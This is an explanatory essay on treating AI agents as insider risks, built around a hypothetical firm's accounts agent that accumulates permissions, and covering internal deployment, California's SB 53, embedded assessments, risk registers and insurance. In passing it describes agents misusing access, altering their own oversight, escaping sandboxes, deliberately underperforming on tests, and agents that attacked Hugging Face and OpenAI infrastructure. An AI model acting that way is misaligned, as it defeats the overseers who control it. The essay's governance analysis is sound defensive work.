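Suppose Fennick introduces an agent in its accounts department. In February, the office manager lets it read the department's mailbox and sort messages from suppliers. In May, the head of software lets it run scripts on the finance server to prepare monthly reports. In September, the head of finance lets it pay invoices of up to £20,000 to companies on the approved supplier list. Each manager assesses one use:

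| Use case | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The agent overlooks a supplier's complaint | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Running code | A script puts wrong figures in a monthly report | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Paying invoices | The agent pays an invoice twice | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The scores are reasonable, and none reaches the 10 that would bring the risk to the managing director. But the agent now has every permission that anyone has given it:

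access of the agent = access for mail ∪ access for code ∪ access for invoices

The symbol ∪ means that the agent's access includes everything in any of the three sets. A fraudster posing as a supplier could email the department and ask it to use a new bank account. If the agent treats the message as genuine, it can change the account number with a script and pay the next invoice to the new account. The head of finance had relied on the approved supplier list as a control, without knowing that the agent could edit it.

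Fennick could instead have used three separate agents that cannot exchange information. The register would list the same three uses with the same scores, but no single agent could complete the fraud. The register therefore cannot represent the size of this hazard.

A list by actor does show the difference:

| Actor | Reads | Can change | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | Mailbox | Nothing | Nothing |
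| Finance manager | Mailbox and ledger | Supplier list | Nothing |
| Head of finance | Ledger | Nothing | Any approved invoice |
| Accounts agent | Mailbox and ledger | Supplier list, through scripts | Invoices up to £20,000 |

Fennick would never let one clerk both change a supplier's bank details and pay the supplier. Accountants call this rule segregation of duties, and anyone who knows it can see that the agent breaks it. An assessor might score the risk of combining these permissions at likelihood 2 and severity 5, which would escalate it to the managing director.

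The list is useful only if somebody correctly records what each permission allows. The head of software approved "running scripts on the finance server", which includes changing the supplier list. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three permissions can combine in four ways (three pairs and one set of three), but ten can combine in 1,013. Most combinations are harmless, so a company would do better to start with a short list of dangerous ones.

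An AI agent can accumulate access, as employees do when they change departments and keep their old permissions. The agent can accumulate it faster, because a company can give it a new task without hiring or moving anyone.

### Nadella's proposal

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October that companies treat models much as they treat powerful employees. His *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) argues that a model need not be malicious to be an insider risk, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He therefore recommends that companies "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

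The controls on what a model can read and do must sit outside the model, where it cannot change them. Nadella traces this idea to a security principle from the 1970s. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, continuous tests of the whole system, a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task, and prompt disclosure of failures. No model should check its own work, and important outcomes should not depend on a single model.

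Microsoft has a commercial interest in Nadella's advice, because it sells software for managing accounts and permissions and its cloud service offers models from several developers. The advice on permissions is still sound, and people who don't sell such software give it too. The advice to use several models is weaker, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Nadella argues that companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. In a risk register, this means setting the likelihood at its maximum and estimating only how much damage the agent's access allows. This is easier for Fennick, which can count permissions more easily than it can predict a model's behaviour. In the accounts department, a limit of £100,000 a day across all copies of the agent would reduce the possible loss from £12 million to £100,000.

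The assumption is less helpful when Fennick has to decide how much access is worth granting. If an agent were certain to misuse every permission, it should have none, but then it could do no work. To choose a sensible limit, the managing director needs some idea of how likely misuse is. Nadella's essay sets aside whether models have the goals their developers intended, and it offers no way to estimate the likelihood of misuse.

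### Whether access management already covers models

Most large companies already have identity and access management, the software and procedures that control who may open or change what. Someone could reasonably object that Fennick needs nothing new, because it can give the accounts agent its own account, list its permissions, and review them every quarter as it does for staff. Nadella himself stresses that companies have refined these practices over decades.

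The objection is largely right about the record. Access systems are already organized by actor, and many can flag combinations of permissions that break segregation of duties. Developers are adapting the method to agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that a company enables only for a particular task. It also describes software that Google uses to check each proposed action against fixed rules and then allow it, block it or ask the user.

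Fennick would have to fix two problems first. If the agent works through the clerk's account, the list shows one actor where there are two. If Fennick instead runs the same model behind two accounts, one with permission to change the supplier list and the other with permission to pay, the system would show two actors and no broken rule. A second clerk might notice that the new bank details look odd, but a second copy of the same model may well act on the same false email as the first. Separate accounts for agents, and a column for the model behind each, would make both problems visible.

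A harder problem is that permissions do not show what an actor is likely to do with them. If Fennick's supplier replaced the model again, the quarterly review would find the same permissions. Access management can therefore limit the damage but cannot show how likely it is.

### Developers that use their own models

A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it to customers, and may never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. One of its examples is GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before release.

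Stix and colleagues distinguished three kinds of permission: reading things such as code and research results, writing new code, and executing actions such as starting an experiment. They expected advanced models to hold several at once, because an agent that does research needs computing power, software tools and access to earlier results. The agent might even be able to change its successor's training or its own oversight systems. They acknowledged that no public evidence showed which permissions developers granted.

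The accumulation in Fennick's accounts department can also happen here. A developer might separately approve the use of AI to write training code, review code and start training runs. If one model does all three jobs, it can write a change, approve it and put it into effect. Nadella's separation is also harder to achieve here, because the model may be writing the software that controls its own access.

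OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has since provided evidence about the amount of internal use. It reports that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

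The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000. In mid-August, the median was just over $600, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI calculated both medians the same way, use roughly quadrupled in about three months without requiring any change to a risk register that had an entry for "research coding".

OpenAI also uses agents outside research. It reports that its legal, finance and recruiting departments had moved most of their AI use to Codex, its coding agent, by about April. These departments handle contracts, payments and job applications, so OpenAI also has the same problem as companies that don't develop AI.

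Spending is an imperfect measure of risk, since one agent can run up a large bill in a sandbox while another does serious damage with one command. Similarly, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 workdays measure how long agents run, not what they achieve. Running time matters for insider risk, however, because even an agent that fails at its task can misuse its access. OpenAI said in its September report on research acceleration that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

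Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies' strongest models should never be released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that staff were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. Others wanted to stop training new ones. These anonymous accounts don't establish how common the views are, but both companies took the concerns seriously in their replies. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

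Reserving a model for internal use would protect the public from misuse by customers but would not reduce insider risk. It might increase that risk if the developer gave the model more work to recover the lost income. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They had not received that access legitimately, so the case is only partly one of insider risk.

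Stix and colleagues recommended that developers test models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, before using them internally. They also recommended rules on who may use internal models, a team and a board to oversee them, and emergency plans made with governments. OpenAI has adopted some of these measures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

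### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared the main US and EU rules in January 2026 and found that two state laws dealt with internal use most explicitly, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives large developers of frontier models four duties that concern internal use:

- They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
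- They must review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally".
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- If they report a critical safety incident, they must state whether it involved internal use.

The law does not define "extensively". A few researchers might start using a model in January, and by June it might do half of the company's coding. The developer could choose almost any point in between as the start of extensive use. Developers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are substantial enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper warn that small changes can add up to a large one even if the company considers each of them immaterial, much like the approvals in Fennick's accounts department, each of which looked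 minor.

The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public, but amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, since an exact description of an agent's permissions would help an attacker. But it leaves the state office as almost the only outside reader, and that office receives a summary without the underlying test results.

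The advocacy group ARI objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies comply with SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

The duty to report incidents has a high threshold. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deception against its developer's controls counts if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly gave itself extra permissions but was noticed before it did any damage might meet neither condition.

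New York's law imposes nearly the same duties on internal use and also requires developers to register with the state. According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's AI Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code and model weights, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a system left the developer's custody. None of these rules would help with Fennick's accounts agent, because they concern developers and severe risks.

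### Outside assessors inside the company

SB 53 leaves developers to describe their own internal use, and an outsider who tests a model over the internet cannot see what the model may do inside the company. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, therefore argue for embedded assessments, in which independent assessors would work in the developer's offices with similar access to systems, documents and staff as employees who do comparable work. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site.

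METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. The second was METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The assessors planned two days on site and needed six, and the AI analysis of the records cost roughly $400,000. Both assessments were small, but the first is good evidence that an outsider can find faults the company has missed.

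Charnock and colleagues want assessors to cover monitoring, alignment, and the permissions and other security controls on agents. For the last of these, assessors could check whether each agent's tools and passwords match its task, and how the company decides to grant more. This would in effect be an independent check of a list organized by actor. Such checks are needed, since Anthropic has said that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes.

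A company's own figures can also mislead even when they are true. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of agent activity went unmonitored, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An assessor with access to the system could have asked which activity went unmonitored.

Embedded assessors may see trade secrets, and a company that invites them risks embarrassment that its competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues think vetting, confidentiality agreements and limited redactions can deal with most of these risks. They recommend continuous assessment, public reports at least every quarter, and a way for assessors to take serious findings to the board.

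In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The Apollo pilot is the most relevant to the problem of models as insiders. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and investigate, among other things, whether models try to subvert controls during internal deployment.

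The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of alignment tests and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may study at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. The restriction is awkward because the public has no other way to learn about such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

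According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment.

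Voluntary access also affects what assessors can ask for. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with AI companies influenced the design of the exercise, including the option for companies to withdraw silently. A reader of such a report cannot tell whether a company with worse results has withdrawn.

### The four tests for a model insider

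"Insider risk" is an established term, but a company should record whether the source is a person, a model, or a person who controls a model. The company can discipline an employee, but it has to replace a faulty model or withdraw its access.

A list of use cases has no entry for the access an agent accumulates across them, and the list is the same whether one agent or three do the work. A list organized by actor can represent this hazard if it includes every agent, the model behind it, and everything its permissions allow in practice.

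Fennick can estimate the severity from payment limits, the number of copies and how long problems take to notice. The likelihood is much less certain, although the developer's tests give some indication. For a developer, even the severity is hard to estimate, because an agent that interferes with training could affect a later model that is not yet in use.

None of the three managers who approved the accounts agent can own the combined risk, because each controls only one permission. Fennick's managing director can, and could solve most of the problem by removing the agent's access to the supplier list. A developer's senior executives have the same authority over their own agents, but they depend on those agents for a growing share of the company's research, which makes it harder for them to withdraw access.

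## Other ways to organise the record

A list of actors stays the same when a supplier replaces the model behind an agent. Developers, regulators and insurers keep other kinds of record, and each of these misses something too:

| What each record is about | Hazards it suits | What it loses | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Unplanned abilities, escapes from tests | How customers combine the model with other systems | The developer |
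| A capability | Abilities that developers already watch for | Harm from weak models that many people use | The developer and outside testers |
| A shared dependency | Deployments failing together | How likely the failure is | Suppliers and their customers |
| An actor | Misuse of access | What a new model version would do with the same access | The company that runs the agent |
| A scenario | Any of the four, once somebody thinks of it | Events that nobody imagines | Several organisations, each with a part |

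### Models

The EU's AI Act gives model developers some duties that apply however customers use the model. If a general-purpose model has what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply. Signatories must assess risks including cyber-attacks and loss of control, so a developer that follows the code has somewhere to record a dangerous ability that no customer uses.

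The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as Hacker and colleagues explain. For language models, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, the figure is 1.08 × 10^25, which is above it. Neither figure depends on how many banks or hospitals use the model.

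The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, instead bases its systemic-risk duties on reach, applying them once a platform has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They also describe risks that arise only when a platform or public institution builds a model into its work, as when police decide where to send officers using a predictive system that repeats old biases. The developer's tests would not reveal this harm because it depends on what the police do with the predictions.

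Under Article 53, companies that build a model into their own systems are entitled to documentation of its capabilities and limitations. The fuller risk assessment goes to the regulator.

### Capabilities

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must have particular safeguards in place. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings work this way. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. Most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary.

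The advantage of this kind of record is that it includes an entry for an ability, such as cyber-attack, before any model has it. The developer knows in advance what to test for and what it has promised to do. The developer can also act on an inconclusive result. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

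A threshold is only as good as the measurement behind it. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model succeeds at 50% of some large class of attacks, and its new model succeeds at 44 of 100 sample tasks. The standard error is:

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 5 percentage points

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 54%, so the model may already be over the threshold. The developer could instead add the safeguards at a measured 40%, to leave a margin for such errors. But a margin chosen for random error may be far too small if the model recognises the test and does badly on purpose.

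Thresholds are also of little use for identifying harm from ordinary abilities. Pymetrics' hiring models could only recommend or pass over applicants, so they would never have come near a threshold for dangerous capabilities, however many employers used them.

### Shared dependencies

A supplier-concentration register has one entry for each supplier or component, with links to everything that relies on it. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and insurers have had to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. Supervisors can compare the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on, which no firm could do from its own contracts alone.

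This suits AI models well because there are few large suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A register can show who would lose service if one of these developers failed, but like Fennick's list of suppliers, it misses both shared errors and models hidden inside other vendors' products.

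### Actors

Fennick could add more than permissions to its list of agents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends clear and enforceable limits on an agent's authority and autonomy. It also recommends assessing the whole sequence of an agent's actions as well as its final output.

In the accounts fraud, for example, each step was within the agent's authority and the final payment would have looked ordinary. A limit on autonomy could have stopped the fraud, such as a rule that the agent must ask a person before paying any account whose details changed in the past 30 days.

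Fennick can write this record without its supplier's help, at least for the agents it knows about. But the record does not cover agents outside the company, including the ones its supplier is testing.

### Scenarios

In a stress test, a company picks a bad event and works out how it would affect every part of the business at once. Suppose Fennick asks what five working days without its supplier's model, Tern, would cost. Its lawyers can read the contracts themselves. Temporary staff for the phones would cost £8,000, software delays £25,000 and late-payment charges £3,000, for a total of £36,000.

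If the likelihood is between 0.1% and 1% a month, it is between about 1.2% and 11% a year, and the expected loss is roughly £430 to £4,100 a year. A backup that costs £10,000 a year is not worth buying for this purpose even at the top of the range, so Fennick can reasonably accept the risk.

A scenario is the most flexible kind of record, and Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk begins with one. All four hazards can be written as scenarios. But a scenario needs facts from elsewhere. Fennick had to know that all its systems run on Tern to calculate the £36,000, and the stress test itself gave no likelihood.

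### The Berkeley profile

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, UC Berkeley researchers Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) keep the NIST framework's functions and subcategories but write new guidance for developers of general-purpose models. Barrett's 2022 group had left this separate profile for later. It is meant for developers who have little certainty about how people will use their model.

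The scope is wide. Barrett and colleagues include research projects and models that a developer plans to use only internally, so a developer that follows the profile cannot leave out a model because it has no customers. Nine steps are the minimum they expect, and between them the profile's guidance reaches all four hazards to some extent:

| Hazard | Closest wording | What the developer should do |
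|---|---|---|
| An ability nobody planned for | "Emergent behaviors, vulnerabilities, and capabilities" | Test the model adversarially, and test again after each increase in scale |
| An escape or a self-copying model | "Capacity for self-replication"; loss of control | Test for the ability; put agents with hazardous capabilities in a sandbox and limit their internet access |
| Many deployments failing together | "Correlated robustness failures" | Rate the possible harm and consider it when deciding whether to proceed |
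| A model that misuses its access | Deception; goals that differ from what people intended | Set a limit beyond which the organisation will not develop or deploy such an agent |

The guidance on unplanned abilities is the most developed. Barrett and colleagues accept Schaeffer's finding that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly would have looked gradual under different scoring, so they advise developers to look for early signs of an ability in smaller models, while it is easier to respond. They also suggest that developers, like engineers in other fields, keep a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the level of risk they consider unacceptable.

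The profile gives correlated failures a name and a place in the record, which is more than NIST's framework did. Estimating how much harm they could cause is harder. Barrett and colleagues list factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic, and say the impact would typically be greater when more of them are present. They have no scoring system yet, though they may add one. They suggest estimating harm, where possible, in deaths or in quality-adjusted life years, which count both how long people live and how healthy they are. A developer could do this for a model's use in hospitals, but only with information from the hospitals about what would stop working if the model failed.

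A test for self-replication measures what a model can do, but it does not show whether a particular sandbox has a way out. For that question, the developer also needs ordinary security guidance, and Barrett and colleagues say their profile does not supply everything a company needs to secure its network equipment.

One example of a proposed limit for agents that misuse their access is that an organisation would not develop or deploy an agent that can cause physical or psychological harm and has a "substantial chance" of not following human intentions, if nobody can adequately prevent or detect this. The rule is sensible, but each developer has to decide what counts as substantial. It also concerns the agent's abilities and goals, so a company would have to read it alongside a list of what the agent can access.

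NIST lets an organisation record that it cannot measure a risk. Barrett and colleagues add that the organisation should not ignore the risk for that reason, but should assess it qualitatively, keep the entry open and return to it. This keeps the hazard on the record, but the managing director may still see the same unresolved entry each year.

The Berkeley group has since written another profile, which covers agents because they present risks that model-centred approaches cannot adequately address, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Five of the new profile's six authors had worked on the 2025 profile, which extended NIST's framework from systems to models. Thirteen months later, they evidently thought the framework also needed extending to agents.

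### The smallest repair for Fennick

Fennick can keep its register of uses. It needs three additions:

- **A record for each model version**, with the developer's capability ratings and the date somebody last checked them.
- **A record for each AI system**, with links to the uses it serves and the model version it runs on. The record also lists what the system can read, what it can change or pay, and what contains it.
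- **A record for each hazard that extends beyond one use**, with a name, links to the models and systems involved, a range for likelihood and severity, and an owner.

Fennick's four systems all run on the September version of Tern:

| System | Uses | Can read | Can change or pay | What contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract system | Summarising contracts | Contract archive | Nothing | No internet access |
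| Customer assistant | Answering customers | Customers' messages, lease database | Lease notes | Cannot run programs |
| Coding agent | Writing code | Source code, lease notes | Source code, booking system | One sandbox |
| Accounts agent | Sorting mail, preparing reports, paying invoices | Mailbox, ledger | Supplier list, invoices up to £20,000 | Limits on its account |

There is no need for a separate list of which systems influence each other, because Fennick can work it out. System A can influence system B if:

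(what A can change) ∩ (what B can read) is not empty

The symbol ∩ means the items that are in both sets. The intersection identifies the route from the customer assistant to the coding agent through the lease notes. With forty systems, a simple program could check all 1,560 ordered pairs, and people would need to judge only the pairs whose sets overlap.

The first two additions distinguish between situations that look the same in a list of uses, such as Tern in March and Tern in September, or one accounts agent and three. The hazard records are necessary because the other records contain facts but no estimate or owner.

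Fennick can now open entries that did not fit its old register:

| Hazard | Basis for its size | Owner | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern becomes able to attack software | The developer's ratings and what Fennick's systems can reach | Managing director | Delay the update, or take tools away |
| The coding agent breaks out of its sandbox | The developer's tests against similar barriers | Head of software | Add a second barrier |
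| Tern stops working for a week | Six uses, £36,000, 0.1% to 1% a month | Managing director | Accept the risk |
| The accounts agent combines its permissions | The daily payment limit; a rough guess at likelihood | Managing director | Remove access to the supplier list |

All four entries have a name, a record and an owner who can act. The estimates of their size are rough, but good enough to choose a first step. For example, removing the agent's access to the supplier list costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile over a very wide range of likelihoods.

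The repair requires somebody to update the records whenever a manager grants a permission or the supplier changes Tern. An outdated list could be worse than none if people trust it. Fennick could reduce the work by drawing permissions directly from its access management software.

### What a customer still cannot know

Even with perfect records of its own, Fennick would not know what untested abilities Tern has, how often a fault will affect every copy of the model, or which other companies would compete with it for temporary staff in the same week. It also would not know whether the supplier is testing a more dangerous model, or how well that test is contained.

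Fennick can ask its supplier for information about risks. Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies building on a model request the information they need to identify risks, and that developers supply risk information those companies could not assess themselves. Suppliers may refuse, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Barrett and colleagues repeat a suggestion from NIST's Playbook that buyers treat a supplier's obstruction as a sign of increased risk. Fennick could therefore record "supplier declined to answer" and use that entry when it next chooses a supplier.

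### The White House accord

Some of the missing information may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

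The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also requires companies to ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That wording closely fits test escapes, and it could cover some misuse of access inside the company. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, concern what happens at one developer, so they would not show the risk of many customers failing together.

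The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, one company's minimum could be much lower than another's.

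Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because an auditor who helped design a control has a reason to find that it works. Desai also warns that customers could mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement.

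Fennick would need to know who did the audit, which safeguards the auditor examined and what the auditor left out. Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee. Their findings, like the summaries that California's SB 53 requires, may never reach a customer.

### How insurers treat shared losses

Fennick's managing director can also insure against a risk, but insurers have trouble with failures that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £2 million loss, so expected claims are £20 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed £40 million in fewer than one year in 500.

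Now suppose that 80% of these companies depend equally on three model developers. If a fault at one developer causes a loss for every company that depends on it, the claims are:

1,000 × 0.80 / 3 × £2 million ≈ £533 million

That is nearly 27 times a year's expected claims. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and they can estimate it only if they know which models their policyholders use.

Trout and colleagues find that most insurers do not yet price the risk from AI agents. Existing cyber or liability policies cover most of this risk without mentioning AI, which is known as "silent coverage". In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but they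 suggest that some insurers are too optimistic.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers track AI exposure across all their policies. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, would develop catastrophe scenarios and model how losses could accumulate. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and so has a commercial interest in the market the report recommends. The report's estimate of how quickly claims data goes out of date is still useful. The length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so it grows about eightfold in a year. Last year's claims therefore come from much less capable agents, and Trout and colleagues suggest using tests of current agents to help set prices.

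In the meantime, some insurers are excluding AI losses. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable, such as failures of upstream model providers. This protects insurers from bankruptcy but leaves policyholders exposed. Fennick could have a policy that pays when the customer assistant misquotes a fee but not when a fault in Tern stops the whole company.

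For the largest losses, the report suggests a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Its worst case is an event with about $100 billion in direct damage that costs the economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw coverage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a similar withdrawal of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft.

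### Whose job it is

One view is that developers and regulators should be responsible for these hazards, so a customer's register is not defective for leaving them out. Developers have the models, the test results and the power to stop a release. If 10,000 customers each tried to estimate whether Tern can attack software, their estimates would be poor, whereas the developer can test this once for all of them. Fennick also cannot act on many of these risks.

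Barrett and colleagues offer a principle that supports this view. An organisation should take responsibility for a task if it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain from developer to user. For most questions about a model's abilities or its behaviour in tests, that organisation is the developer.

The opposing view is that customers bear the losses and choose their dependencies. Fennick chose to run four systems on one model and to give its accounts agent access to the supplier list. Its AI supplier may not know about either decision, and it earns more when customers rely on it more. If insurers exclude failures of upstream models, Fennick also cannot pass the loss to them. As long as developers' commitments are voluntary, a customer that leaves everything to its supplier has little protection if the supplier does the job badly.

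The principle of Barrett and colleagues supports part of this view too, because Fennick has far more information than its supplier about its own systems. The two views conflict less once the hazard is in two parts:

expected loss to Fennick = probability of a fault in the model × loss to Fennick if it happens

The developer is better placed to estimate and reduce the probability. Only Fennick can estimate and reduce its own loss, by limiting permissions or arranging a backup. Neither can add up the losses of every company that depends on Tern, but a regulator could, as could an insurer with enough of those companies as customers.

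This division also helps decide what Fennick's register can leave out. Omitting escapes from the supplier's laboratory is not a serious defect, because an entry for them would rarely change anything Fennick does beyond its ordinary defences against intruders. But if the register does not show that six uses depend on Tern, or that one agent can both edit a supplier's record and pay that supplier, Fennick will make decisions about its own systems without facts it could easily have collected.
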